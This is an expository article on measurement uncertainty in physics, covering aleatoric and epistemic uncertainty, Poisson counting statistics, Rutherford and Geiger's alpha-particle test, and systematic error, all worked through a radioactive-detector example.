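# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in physical measurement

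## Measurement error, uncertainty and two meanings of probability

Physical measurements rarely return the exact value of a quantity, so scientists publish the measured value with an uncertainty, an estimate of how far it may lie from the true value. This uncertainty usually has both an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* (a die), is uncertainty about an outcome that remains even for someone who fully knows the law generating it. Radioactive decay is a standard source, because atoms decay at unpredictable moments. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek *episteme* (knowledge), comes from not knowing the law, its parameters or the state of the apparatus, as when an instrument's properties are poorly known.

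In a simple example, a laboratory places a radioactive sample in front of a detector for 100 seconds, and the detector records 10,000 decays. The detector's efficiency, the fraction of decays it registers, is 0.25, so the recorded rate of 100 per second implies 400 decays per second in the sample, an activity of 400 becquerels (Bq). The efficiency comes from a single calibration, in which a reference source with an expected output of exactly 10,000 decays produced 2,500 counts.

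Radioactive counts follow the Poisson law, so by chance a count typically differs from its long-run average by about its own square root. That is 100 (1%) for the sample's 10,000 counts and 50 (2%) for the calibration's 2,500. The sample count therefore contributes an uncertainty of 4 Bq to the activity, and the efficiency contributes 8 Bq.

If the sample decays slowly enough for its activity to stay practically the same, repeat counts on the same detector might give 9,930 tomorrow and 10,110 the day after, which correspond to 397 and 404 Bq. The laboratory would divide by the same efficiency, 0.25, each time. If the detector's true efficiency is 0.255, all of these results will tend to be 2% too high, and no number of further counts will reveal the error. Another laboratory, with its own detector and calibration, would get a different count and also have a different error in its efficiency.

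### Error and uncertainty

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reproduces from a joint committee of eight international bodies, is the official vocabulary for such cases. The measurand is the quantity the experimenter intends to measure, here the activity of the sample. A careful definition includes a date, since the activity of every radioactive sample falls with time. The vocabulary gives the example of a steel rod, whose length at 23 °C differs from its length at 20 °C. If the measurand is the length at 20 °C, someone who measures the rod in a warmer room has to correct the result.

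Error is the measured value minus a reference value, which in most of what follows is the true value of the measurand. If the laboratory measures 400 Bq and the sample's true activity is 392 Bq, the error is +8 Bq. This is a definite number, but the laboratory cannot calculate it without knowing the true activity. In calibration, the laboratory can calculate the error relative to a reference whose value it already trusts.

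Uncertainty describes the state of knowledge after a measurement. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) calls it the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee's working groups could not agree to adopt this wording for the next edition of the vocabulary. Laboratories nearly always express the doubt as a number with the same unit as the measurand.

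A small error and a small uncertainty need not go together. Suppose the sample's true activity is exactly 400 Bq. The first laboratory's result is then perfectly accurate by luck, but it still carries an uncertainty of almost 9 Bq because the laboratory cannot tell from its records that the error is zero. A second laboratory counts the same sample for ten times as long, with a detector it has calibrated to 0.5%. Its technician sets the sample slightly closer to the detector than the reference source stood, so the detector catches 27% of the decays instead of the 25% found in calibration. This laboratory reports 432 Bq with an uncertainty of about 2.5 Bq, so its error of 32 Bq is about thirteen times its stated uncertainty. Metrologists would call the result precise, because repeated counts will agree closely, but inaccurate.

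*Understanding Data Uncertainty*, by the philosophers of science Bokulich and Parker, explains what it means to state a small uncertainty. On the older conception, it is a claim that the possible error is small. On the newer one, which they call epistemic, it is a claim only that current information narrowly limits the values one can reasonably give to the measurand. The second laboratory's report is false on the older conception, but on the newer one it may be a fair summary of what the staff knew, since nobody had noticed the misplaced sample. On either conception, an effect that no one has thought of can still mislead a reader.

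### Standard deviation, quadrature and correlation

The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation. Suppose that five days of counting gave 394, 398, 400, 402 and 406 Bq. The mean is 400, and the results differ from it by 6, 2, 0, 2 and 6. The average of the squares of these differences, 16, is the variance, and its square root, 4 Bq, is the standard deviation. (To estimate the spread of all possible results from these five, one would divide the sum of squares by four rather than five.) When results follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68% of them fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

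When errors are unrelated, their variances add, rather than their standard deviations. Counting contributes a variance of 16 and efficiency a variance of 64, so the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 8²) = √80 ≈ 8.94 Bq. Physicists call this adding in quadrature. The larger term dominates, so even if the laboratory counted long enough to make the 4 Bq negligible, the combined standard deviation would fall only from 8.94 to about 8 Bq.

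The rule depends on the two errors being uncorrelated, meaning that a high value of one does not tend to accompany a high or low value of the other. That is a reasonable assumption here because nothing connects the chance fluctuation in today's count with the one during calibration. If the errors always rose and fell together, their uncertainties would add directly, to 12 Bq. OIML therefore requires calculations of combined uncertainty to include any correlation between the inputs.

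The results from two different days are correlated because they share one value of the efficiency, so an error in that value shifts both in the same direction. Of the variance of 80 in each result, 64 is common to both, which gives a correlation coefficient of 64/80, or 0.8. The difference between the two results has a standard deviation of only 5.7 Bq, although each result has an uncertainty of almost 9 Bq. If two laboratories use separate detectors, calibrations and reference sources, the correlation is zero and the standard deviation of the difference is 12.6 Bq. Agreement from one day to the next on a single detector is therefore weak evidence that the result is right.

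### Frequency and degree of belief

Each of these standard deviations implies a probability, and the word has two meanings. The first is long-run frequency. For example, a 100-second count has a 68% probability of falling within 100 of its average. The laboratory can test this by leaving the sample in place and repeating the count a thousand times, and about 680 of the counts should fall inside the range.

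The statement that the detector's efficiency has a 68% probability of lying between 0.245 and 0.255 is most naturally read as a degree of belief, because the detector has only one efficiency. On this reading, the 68% expresses how strongly the calibration supports the range. Someone who reserves the word "probability" for frequencies can reinterpret the statement as a claim about many calibrations, rather than the one this laboratory performed. If many laboratories calibrated their detectors in this way, about 68% of their ranges would contain the true efficiency of the detector being calibrated.

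The philosopher Ian Hacking traced the origins of probability's two meanings in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). Its first chapter, *An absent family of ideas*, distinguishes the degree of belief that evidence warrants from the tendency of some chance devices to produce stable frequencies. It argues that no substantial body of thinkers had deliberately grasped either idea before Pascal's time. The second chapter, *Duality*, places the birth of probability in the decade around 1660. Christiaan Huygens published the first probability textbook in 1657. The *Port Royal Logic*, the first book to put numbers on something called "probability", and the London merchant John Graunt's inferences from mortality records both appeared in 1662.

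*The History of Emergences* (Daston, 2007), a review of the second edition of Hacking's book, summarises his explanation. An older sense of "probable", which described an opinion backed by authority, merged with the idea that things themselves carry signs of other things, as a symptom is a sign of a disease. Critics have disputed the dating. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found similar notions of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and Hacking later acknowledged the force of their point. The double meaning is easier to confirm than its date. As Daston observes, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain can mean that the forecasters are 70% certain, or that rain fell on 70% of similar days in the past, and people slide from one meaning to the other without noticing.

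Probability can be read as frequency or as belief without changing the mathematics. Daston notes that the axioms the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933 are consistent with either interpretation. The square root of 16 plus 64 is 8.94 whether the two terms describe frequencies, beliefs or one of each, so a correct sum in quadrature is no evidence that the total has a clear meaning.

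### Two distinctions that people run together

OIML defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably when one repeats the measurement, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Both definitions depend on the repetition conditions, meaning what the experimenter holds fixed and what may vary. Under repeatability conditions the procedure, operators, instrument and place stay the same over a short period, which roughly describes the count tomorrow on the same detector. Under intermediate precision conditions the place stays the same, but the period is longer and the laboratory may recalibrate. Under reproducibility conditions the places, operators and instruments differ, as with the laboratory in another city.

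Whether an error is random or systematic depends on the choice of conditions. If the laboratory uses one calibration for all the counts, the efficiency error is systematic, and the results scatter by 4 Bq. If it recalibrates the same apparatus before every count, the efficiency error takes a new value each time and becomes random, and the scatter grows to 8.94 Bq. In the first case, the calibration count could easily have been 2,450 or 2,550, but once the laboratory adopted 0.25 as its efficiency, this chance fluctuation became a constant error in every later result. Bokulich and Parker report this dependence on context as one of the concerns that led metrologists to sort uncertainties instead by how they evaluate them (as "Type A" or "Type B").

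"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe what a probability represents. Hickey and Langley (2023), in *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics*, say that probabilities for aleatoric uncertainty are naturally read as frequencies, while those for epistemic uncertainty are subjective. Engineers also use a more practical test. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' spelling) if not.

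That test needs some care with the detector. Counting for 400 seconds instead of 100 would cut the counting uncertainty from 4 to 2 Bq, but this reduces only the uncertainty about the activity. The next 100-second count will still scatter by about 100 counts, however well the laboratory knows the sample, and this scatter is aleatoric. The 4 Bq is the uncertainty that the scatter produces when one uses a single 100-second count to infer a fixed but unknown activity.

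Even the description of chance rests partly on incomplete knowledge. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, point out that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact. Their example is wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, and the estimates improve as the records grow. The same problem affects the detector slightly. The laboratory takes the scatter to be 100 because it recorded 10,000 counts, but the true average might be 10,100, which would make the scatter 100.5.

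The two main sources of uncertainty in the example are the counting error and the efficiency error. When measurements are repeated on the same detector, the counting error is random and the efficiency error is systematic. The probability attached to the counting error is aleatoric, while that attached to the efficiency error is epistemic, because the detector has a single efficiency that the laboratory does not know exactly. This pattern is common enough that people treat "random" and "aleatoric" as synonyms, and likewise "systematic" and "epistemic".

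The distinction between random and systematic error does not always match the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that a technician places the sample by hand each morning, at a slightly different distance from the detector. The resulting error varies unpredictably from day to day, so it is random. But if nobody has ever recorded how the positions vary, any standard deviation that the laboratory assigns to the error is a judgement made without knowing its probability distribution, and that uncertainty is epistemic. The efficiency error is a mixed case. It is constant and unknown, but the laboratory obtained its figure of 2% by applying the Poisson law, a law of chance, to the calibration count.

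Anyone who repeated the count many times on this detector would see a scatter of 4 Bq. No series of counts with this detector and this calibration would show a scatter of 8 Bq or 8.94 Bq. Is the laboratory still justified in combining the 4 Bq and the 8 Bq, and if it reports 400 ± 8.94 Bq, what is the 8.94 Bq the standard deviation of?

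## Random error from a physical law: the Poisson process

The 4 Bq has the simpler origin of the two figures in that sum, because it follows from the Poisson law. The law rests on three assumptions: the counts are independent, so one decay neither triggers nor delays another; the average rate stays constant while the detector runs; and no two counts fall at exactly the same instant, so a short enough interval contains either one count or none. Mathematicians call any series of events with these properties a Poisson process, after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson.

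### From short intervals to the square-root rule

Let μ be the average number of counts in 100 seconds, and divide that time into *n* equal slices. If μ is 10,000 and each slice lasts a microsecond, *n* is 100 million, and the chance of a count in any one slice is μ/*n*, or 1 in 10,000.

Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that counts fall in *k* particular slices and nowhere else is (μ/*n*)^*k* × (1 − μ/*n*)^(*n*−*k*). The number of ways to choose the *k* slices is *n*(*n*−1)…(*n*−*k*+1)/*k*!, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Multiplying the two gives the chance of exactly *k* counts:

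P(*k*) = [*n*(*n*−1)…(*n*−*k*+1)/*k*!] × (μ/*n*)^*k* × (1 − μ/*n*)^(*n*−*k*)

Now let the slices shrink, so that *n* grows without limit. The product *n*(*n*−1)…(*n*−*k*+1) approaches *n*^*k* and cancels the *n*^*k* under μ. The last factor approaches e^(−μ), where e is about 2.718. What remains is the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = μ^*k* e^(−μ) / *k*!

If a weak source gives an average of two counts a minute, the chance of no counts in a given minute is e^(−2), or 13.5%, and the chance of five is 3.6%.

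The same slices give the variance. A slice contains one count with probability *p* = μ/*n* and otherwise none, and the variance of such a quantity is *p*(1 − *p*). Since the slices are independent, their variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*), which equals μ(1 − μ/*n*). As *n* grows this approaches μ. The variance of a Poisson count therefore equals its average, the standard deviation is √μ, and the relative error is √μ/μ, or 1/√μ. On the detector in the example, which records about 100 counts per second, the rule gives these figures:

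| Counting time | Average count | Standard deviation | Relative error | Uncertainty in activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 100 | 10 | 10% | 40 Bq |
| 100 s | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 4 Bq |
| 10,000 s | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 Bq |

As counting time increases, the scatter in the count grows more slowly than the count itself, so the relative error falls. Reducing the relative error tenfold takes a hundred times as long, and the measurement in the last row takes almost three hours.

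Real atoms meet the assumptions only approximately, because a sample contains a finite number of atoms and each can decay only once. The exact distribution of the count is binomial, like that of the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Its variance is the average multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that a given atom produces a count. Croft and Burr (2021), in *Essential Statistical Concepts*, work out *p* for a gram of uranium-235, which contains about 2.6 × 10²¹ atoms. With a typical detector and 1,000 seconds of counting, *p* is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the correction is far too small to matter. It does matter for a short-lived substance in an efficient detector. If a sample were counted for one half-life at an efficiency of 0.25, one atom in eight would produce a count, and the true scatter would be about 6% smaller than the Poisson figure.

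*Measurement Uncertainty* (2004), a chapter of a US Environmental Protection Agency manual for radiation laboratories, describes a case in which counts are not independent. An atom of radon-222 decays into a series of short-lived products, and a detector may register several of these decays one after another. The counts then arrive in related groups, so their scatter exceeds the square root of the total.

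### A scatter known in advance

A laboratory can tell from a single count *N* roughly how much a second count would differ, because √*N* estimates the standard deviation. According to the EPA, this estimate is typically off by about 5% when the average count is 100 but by more than 63% when the average is 1, and the agency recommends √(*N* + 1) for very low counts. At 10,000 counts, the estimate is good to about 0.5%.

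No comparable law covers a balance or a thermometer. Someone who weighs an object once learns nothing about the scatter of the readings, which depends on draughts, friction, the electronics and the operator's hands. To find it, they must repeat the weighing or look up earlier repetitions. In an EPA example, ten repeat measurements of a quantity range from 12.128 to 12.139, with a standard deviation of 0.0034. *Statistics*, a review for particle physicists (Cowan and Lista, 2025), gives the uncertainty of such an estimate as roughly 1/√(2*n*) of the standard deviation for *n* readings that follow a normal curve. For ten readings, that is 22%. It would take about 20,000 readings to estimate a balance's scatter as precisely as a single count of 10,000 gives the scatter in counting.

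Metrologists call an uncertainty Type A if they evaluate it from a series of repeated observations and Type B if they evaluate it any other way. The square-root rule gives the uncertainty of a count without repeated observations, so EPA classes that uncertainty as Type B, even though counting error is a standard example of random error.

The scatter among twenty repeat weighings includes the effect of every disturbance that varied during them, even those nobody had anticipated. The square root of a single count accounts only for Poisson scatter, so it underestimates the random error if anything else varies. Laboratories therefore need evidence that their counts follow a Poisson distribution.

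### Rutherford and Geiger's test

Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger carried out the classic test at Manchester, and the mathematician Harry Bateman supplied the theory. *The probability variations in the distribution of α particles* (Rutherford, Geiger and Bateman, 1910) explains that an atom emitting an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) might conceivably set off the disintegration of its neighbours, in which case the particles would arrive in clusters. Egon von Schweidler had already predicted in 1905 that decay should follow the square-root rule, and several experimenters had confirmed it by balancing the electric currents from two sources against each other, but counting individual particles was a more direct test.

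Their source was a small disk coated with polonium, inside an evacuated tube with a zinc sulphide screen at one end. Each alpha particle that struck the screen made a faint flash. An observer watched about one square millimetre of the screen through a microscope and closed an electric circuit by hand at each flash, which left a mark on a moving tape. The observer counted for three to five minutes, rested for several more, and recorded about 2,000 flashes a day for five days. Because polonium decays appreciably over that period, the experimenters moved the disk slightly closer to the screen each day to keep the average rate nearly constant.

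They then divided the tape into 2,608 intervals of 7.5 seconds, which contained 10,097 particles in all, an average of 3.87 per interval. Bateman derived the Poisson distribution by following how the probability of each number of particles changes from one instant to the next, and this average was all that the formula needed. Multiplying each probability by 2,608 gave the expected number of intervals:

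| Particles in the interval | Intervals observed | Intervals expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 54 |
| 1 | 203 | 210 |
| 2 | 383 | 407 |
| 3 | 525 | 525 |
| 4 | 532 | 508 |
| 5 | 408 | 394 |
| 6 | 273 | 254 |
| 7 | 139 | 140 |
| 8 | 45 | 68 |
| 9 | 27 | 29 |
| 10 or more | 16 | 17 |

Rutherford and colleagues judged the agreement excellent and concluded that the particles are emitted at random, but did not measure how good the fit was. Snow (1911), in *Note on the Paper by Prof. E. Rutherford, F.R.S., and H. Geiger*, measured it with the chi-squared test, which was then about ten years old. Chi-squared is the sum, over all rows, of the squared gap between the observed and expected numbers divided by the expected number. Snow obtained 13.98, using 21 instead of 17 as the expected number in the last row, which makes little difference. Even if the law were exactly true, about one experiment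 in six would fit worse than this. More than half of the total comes from the row for eight particles, where the observers found 45 intervals and the law predicts 68.

The original paper described the fit as poorer when the same data were grouped into quarter-minute intervals. Snow also corrected this, using the chi-squared test to show that the fit was better, since about 31 experiments in 100 would fit worse.

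### The scatter as a check on the apparatus

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so dividing the variance by the mean gives a quick test of the law. The ratio, called the index of dispersion, should be close to one if the law holds. Suppose the laboratory counts its sample for 100 seconds on six days and obtains 9,930, 10,110, 9,890, 10,040, 10,130 and 9,900. The mean is 10,000. The differences from it are −70, 110, −110, 40, 130 and −100, and their squares add up to 57,600. Dividing by five, one less than the number of counts, gives a variance of 11,520 and a ratio of 1.15.

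For *m* counts, chance alone makes the ratio of variance to mean vary around one with a standard deviation of about √(2/(*m* − 1)), which is 0.63 for six counts. In 95% of such series the ratio would lie between about 0.17 and 2.57, so 1.15 is consistent with chance. With six counts, this test can detect only large faults.

A drift in the rate raises the ratio. Suppose the detector's electronics warm up over the six days and the recorded rate climbs by about 1% a day. Adding −250, −150, −50, 50, 150 and 250 to the same six counts gives 9,680, 9,960, 9,840, 10,090, 10,280 and 10,150. The mean is still 10,000, but the variance is 47,720 and the ratio is 4.8, which chance would produce only a few times in ten thousand. The laboratory should stop relying on the square-root rule and look for the cause. If the rate varies from one count to the next with a relative standard deviation *v*, the ratio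 is about 1 + μ*v*². At 10,000 counts, a 1% variation in the rate doubles the ratio. At the four counts per interval of the polonium experiment, the same variation would raise the ratio by only 0.0004, so that experiment was a very weak test for small drifts, although it was a good test for clustering.

*On the Validity of the Poisson Hypothesis for Low-Level Counting* (Currie, Eijgenhuijsen and Klouda, 1998) reports a drift of this kind in background radiation. The researchers ran a pair of Geiger counters with no sample for about six weeks, in counting periods of roughly one to three days. Most of the background came from muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. The index of dispersion was 4.9. The rate fell when the barometric pressure rose, because denser air absorbs more muons, and a rate variation of roughly 1% would account for the whole excess. Both counters were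 exposed to the same pressure changes, so subtracting one count from the other removed the drift. The index for the difference was 0.44, which is lower than the Poisson law predicts for two independent counters. The researchers suspected that some showers of particles had struck both counters at once.

Dead time, the moment a detector takes to recover after registering a particle, has the opposite effect. The detector misses any particle that arrives during this time. It misses more when particles happen to arrive close together, so dead time reduces high counts more than low ones and makes the series too regular. *Characterization on Practical Photon Counting Receiver in Optical Scattering Communication* (2017) gives an approximate formula in which the variance is the mean minus 2τ times the square of the mean, where τ is the dead time as a fraction of the counting interval. If the detector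 in the example were dead for 100 microseconds after each count, τ would be one millionth, the variance would be 9,800 and its ratio to the mean would be 0.98. The detector would also miss 1% of the particles, and the laboratory would report an activity about 4 Bq too low.

EPA distinguishes two idealised kinds of detector. In a non-paralysable detector, a particle that arrives during the dead time has no effect. In a paralysable detector, such a particle restarts the dead time, so in a very intense beam the recorded rate can fall as the true rate rises. Real detectors usually lie between the two, and at low rates the difference is negligible. The standard correction is to divide the count by the live time, the part of the 100 seconds when the detector was ready. Here the live time is 99 seconds, which raises the rate from 100 to 101 per second.

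Distinguishing a ratio of 0.98 from one with any confidence takes about 20,000 counts, which would last more than three weeks at 100 seconds each. But dead time affects the ratio nearly as much in short intervals as in long ones, so the laboratory could use one-second intervals and finish in under six hours. To detect drift, it should use long intervals, where each count is large.

By the same test, Rutherford and Geiger's data are slightly too regular. Their 2,608 counts have a variance of 3.69 and a mean of 3.87, a ratio of 0.95. A Poisson process should give a ratio of 1, and chance would typically shift it by 0.03. Rutherford and colleagues named missed flashes as the main source of error. If the observer had merged any two flashes less than about a twentieth of a second apart, the ratio would have been about 0.95. Chance alone would give a ratio this low about one time in twenty, so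 the data do not settle whether missed flashes lowered it.

A ratio below one can also come from the source. A single atom or molecule that emits light must absorb energy again before it can emit another photon, so its photons are spaced more evenly than in a Poisson process. *Sub-shot-noise emission statistics of a CW-excited single photon source* (2026) calculates the ratio for such an emitter and finds that the detector's dead time changes it further. Anyone who measures a low ratio from such an emitter has to separate the emitter's effect from the detector's.

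The physics of decay justifies the Poisson law only for counts of decays. Many radiocarbon laboratories now use an accelerator to count carbon-14 atoms directly, but still apply the square-root rule. Salazar and Wassenaar (2025), in *Reevaluation of radiocarbon counting statistics on the MICADAS AMS system*, examined two and a half years of such counts from their own instrument in Ottawa. After allowing for trends in the beam, they found that 63% of the results fitted the Poisson law, while 34.2% deviated slightly and 2.8% strongly, with more scatter than the law predicts. The ion source consumes the sample during the measurement and may not do so at a steady rate. Salazar and Wassenaar suggest models with adjustable scatter, including the negative binomial, which describes Poisson counts whose mean varies according to a gamma distribution.

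Apparent failures of the law in radioactive decay itself have had more ordinary causes. Currie and colleagues mention one of the more extensive decay tests, in which significant deviations later proved to be instrumental artefacts.

### Errors that leave the scatter unchanged

The index of dispersion cannot reveal any error that changes the average rate but leaves the counts independent. In the example, the most important such error is in the efficiency. If the detector registers 25.5% of decays instead of 25%, the chance of a count in each microsecond slice rises by 2%, but it is still constant and independent of the other slices. The counts still follow a Poisson law, and their mean and variance both rise by 2%, so the index is still one. For the same reason, Rutherford and colleagues could use an imperfect zinc sulphide screen. If the screen fails to flash for some particles at random,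 the remaining flashes still follow the law.

The test also fails to detect contamination. Suppose a trace of radioactive dust on the sample holder adds two counts per second. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the ratio remains one while the activity comes out 8 Bq too high. A clock that runs 1% slow would also bias the activity without changing the ratio. Two faults can also offset each other, since a little drift may raise the ratio by as much as dead time lowers it.

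Currie and colleagues found a less obvious case in their Geiger counters. A second counter surrounded the one that holds the sample, so that the system could detect muons crossing both and exclude their pulses. In a run of about 16 hours, 585 pulses remained after this exclusion. Their counts, their arrival times and the gaps between them were consistent with a Poisson process. The researchers then measured how long after the nearest preceding muon pulse each one had occurred. Forty-six had followed a muon pulse by less than half a millisecond, when chance would have produced almost none. These were afterpulses, false signals that a Geiger tube occasionally generates just after a real one, and they made up 8% of the apparent background. They had passed the usual tests because the muon pulses that triggered them had been excluded, which made them look like independent events.

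### Whether anyone could predict a decay

If we call the scatter of the next count irreducible, we assume that nobody can learn anything about the individual atoms that would reveal which are about to decay. Quantum mechanics justifies this assumption, but it did not exist in 1910.

On the standard account, the wave function of a nucleus describes it completely. For a nucleus that emits alpha particles, the wave function extends through the energy barrier that holds the particle in, and physicists can use it to calculate the probability of escape per second. Two nuclei in exactly the same state will generally decay at different moments, and no earlier difference between them explains why. The probability per second is also very nearly constant, so an old nucleus is about as likely to decay in the next second as a new one. Even someone who knew everything about the sample could not predict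 the count to better than about 100.

Louis de Broglie proposed a different account in 1927, and David Bohm developed it in 1952. In this theory the alpha particle has a definite position at every moment, and the wave function guides its motion by a deterministic equation. Otherwise identical nuclei decay at different times because their particles started in different places, and the decay times appear random only because we do not know those starting positions.

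Unlike ordinary ignorance, this kind cannot be remedied. Bohmians assume that the hidden positions are distributed according to the square of the wave function, so an outside observer can never know them more precisely than this distribution allows. Measuring the particle's position more closely would alter the wave function, and the nucleus would no longer be in the state whose decay the observer wanted to predict. With this assumption, the theory gives the same half-lives and Poisson scatter as standard quantum mechanics. The physicist Antony Valentini has argued that the assumption could fail for some matter left over from the early universe, which would make finer predictions possible, but no experiment has found any such matter.

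The choice of theory affects what the uncertainty is called more than it affects the laboratory's figures. If aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when the law is fully known, radioactive decay is the purest example under standard quantum mechanics. On Bohm's theory the label is debatable, since a complete description of the nucleus, including the hidden position, would leave no uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's practical test classifies the scatter as aleatoric on both theories, because the modeller sees no way to reduce it. The die that gave aleatoric uncertainty its name is a weaker example than a decaying atom. A thrown die obeys classical mechanics, so someone with a fast enough camera and a good model of the table could in principle predict how it will land.

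Counting experiments cannot decide between the two theories, since both predict the same counts. A variance-to-mean ratio near one also does not show that the chance is fundamental. A computer's random-number generator follows a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the rule and the starting number can predict every value. Yet the counts in a series of decays simulated with it will also have a variance close to their mean.

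## Systematic error: the error that repetition does not change

The scatter of the counts does not reveal a wrong efficiency. The same is true of any error that stays constant from one reading to the next, as a few lines of algebra show.

### The offset and the scatter

Let *T* be the true value of the measurand, *b* a constant offset, and *r*ᵢ the random part of the *i*th reading, which averages to zero in the long run. Each reading is then

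*x*ᵢ = *T* + *b* + *r*ᵢ

The mean of *n* readings is *T* + *b* + r̄, where r̄ is the mean of the random parts. Subtracting this mean from a single reading gives

*x*ᵢ − x̄ = *r*ᵢ − r̄

and the offset has cancelled. The standard deviation depends only on such differences, as does every other measure of scatter, so it has the same value whether *b* is zero or enormous. The five results 394, 398, 400, 402 and 406 Bq have a standard deviation of 4 Bq. If each is 8 Bq too high, the correct figures are 386, 390, 392, 394 and 398 Bq, and their standard deviation is also 4 Bq.

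The offset does affect the mean, and averaging does not reduce it. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the random part of one reading, and *S* the standard deviation that expresses the laboratory's uncertainty about *b*. (Physicists and metrologists dispute whether a constant can have a standard deviation at all. Here *S* is simply the 8 Bq from the calibration.) Barlow (2025), in *Systematics*, a lecture to particle physicists, works out what happens when two readings share an offset. Each has variance *s*² + *S*², and the two have a covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, of *S*². The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. For *n* readings that comes to

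*n*(*s*² + *S*²) + *n*(*n* − 1)*S*² = *ns*² + *n*²*S*²

The mean is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is this expression divided by *n*²:

variance of the mean = *s*²/*n* + *S*²

More readings shrink only the random term. On the detector, with *s* = 4 Bq and *S* = 8 Bq, the formula gives:

| Runs of 100 s | Counting part | Efficiency part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 Bq | 8 Bq | 8.94 Bq |
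| 4 | 2 Bq | 8 Bq | 8.25 Bq |
| 100 | 0.4 Bq | 8 Bq | 8.01 Bq |
| 10,000 | 0.04 Bq | 8 Bq | 8.00 Bq |

The last row would take almost twelve days of counting and reduce the uncertainty by only 0.01 Bq compared with the hundred runs. An analyst who mistakenly treated the hundred results as independent, each with an uncertainty of 8.94 Bq, would divide by ten and report 0.89 Bq, about nine times too small.

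Systematic error limits the precision of large experiments. CERN Courier's *A systematic approach to systematics* (2021) gives the example of the ATLAS experiment's measurement of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. From 14 million decays, ATLAS obtained a statistical uncertainty of 7 MeV (million electronvolts, used here as a unit of mass) and a systematic uncertainty of 18 MeV, which combine in quadrature to 19.3 MeV. Four times as many decays would reduce the total only to 18.3 MeV if the systematic uncertainty stayed the same. Systematic error also limits surveyors' measurements of short distances. *Suppression of Systematic Errors of Electronic Distance Meters* (Braun, Štroner and colleagues, 2015) describes it as generally known that repeating a measurement of 5 to 50 metres with an electronic distance meter does not make it more accurate, because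 much of the error is systematic.

### What the counts cannot separate

Statisticians call this problem a failure of identification. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it always lead to different probability distributions for the data. In the model above, the readings depend on *T* and *b* only through their sum, so infinitely many readings would determine *T* + *b* exactly but leave *T* unknown.

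The efficiency error multiplies the activity instead of adding to it, but the outcome is the same. The Poisson distribution of a 100-second count has one parameter, its average μ, and

μ = 100 × efficiency × activity

An efficiency of 0.25 and an activity of 400 Bq give an average of 10,000 counts in 100 seconds. So do 0.255 and 392.2 Bq, or 0.2 and 500 Bq. All three pairs give the same probability of recording 9,930 counts, or any particular series of counts. Further runs determine the product of efficiency and activity, 100 counts per second, more precisely, but they cannot distinguish between the pairs. Without a calibration, the laboratory could conclude only that the activity is at least about 100 Bq, because a detector cannot record more decays than occur.

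The calibration supplies the missing equation because it determines the efficiency independently of the sample. Extra counting is more useful in the calibration than in the sample measurement. A hundred times as many sample counts would lower the total uncertainty from 8.94 to 8.01 Bq, while a hundred times as many calibration counts would lower it to 4.08 Bq.

Calibration only partly removes the difficulty, because the calibration counts also depend on the product of the efficiency and the reference source's output. If the source emitted 9,900 decays but its certificate gave 10,000, the laboratory would underestimate the efficiency by 1% and overestimate the activity by 4 Bq, and more calibration counts would not reveal the error. The laboratory has to trust whoever certified the source, who compared it with some other standard.

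### Four ways an error can behave

Some errors are neither constant offsets nor random variations that average to zero. Colclough's *Two Theories of Experimental Error* (1987) classifies errors by how they would behave if the experiment were repeated many times. An error is either constant or varying, a varying error is either random or not, and a random error has either a zero or a nonzero mean. The alternatives at each step cover every case without overlapping, so every error falls into exactly one class.

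| Colclough's class | Behaviour under repetition | Example with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | The reference source's certificate is wrong by 1% |
| 2 | Random, with a non-zero mean | Each day a technician sets the sample down by hand, on average slightly too close |
| 3 | Random, with a mean of zero | Poisson scatter in the sample count |
| 4 | Varies, but not randomly | The electronics warm up and the recorded rate climbs |

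An error that varies randomly about a non-zero mean is the sum of a constant and a random error with zero mean. If the error is *e* and its long-run mean is *m*, then *e* = *m* + (*e* − *m*). The term *m* is the same in every measurement, while *e* − *m* varies randomly with a mean of zero. Averaging many measurements brings the random part towards zero but leaves *m* unchanged.

Such errors arise easily in measurements of length. *Submicrometer Linewidth Metrology In the Optical Microscope* describes a target that sits at a slightly different angle each time someone inserts it into the instrument. A tilt to either side makes the line on the target look wider, since the apparent width is the true width divided by the cosine of the angle. If the tilts are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2°, the widths will scatter by about 0.09% and will be 0.06% too large on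 average, so a random and symmetrical cause produces a constant error.

Colclough classes three kinds of error as systematic: constant errors, the constant part of mixed errors, and errors that vary non-randomly. He suspected that the last kind was much more common than experimenters realised. Unlike a constant error, it can show up in the results if the laboratory keeps them in chronological order. He advises finding the weakness in the experiment's control and repeating the work. Failing that, the experimenter should estimate the widest range over which the uncontrolled condition could have varied. If nobody can find the source, Colclough says that no final uncertainty can be calculated.

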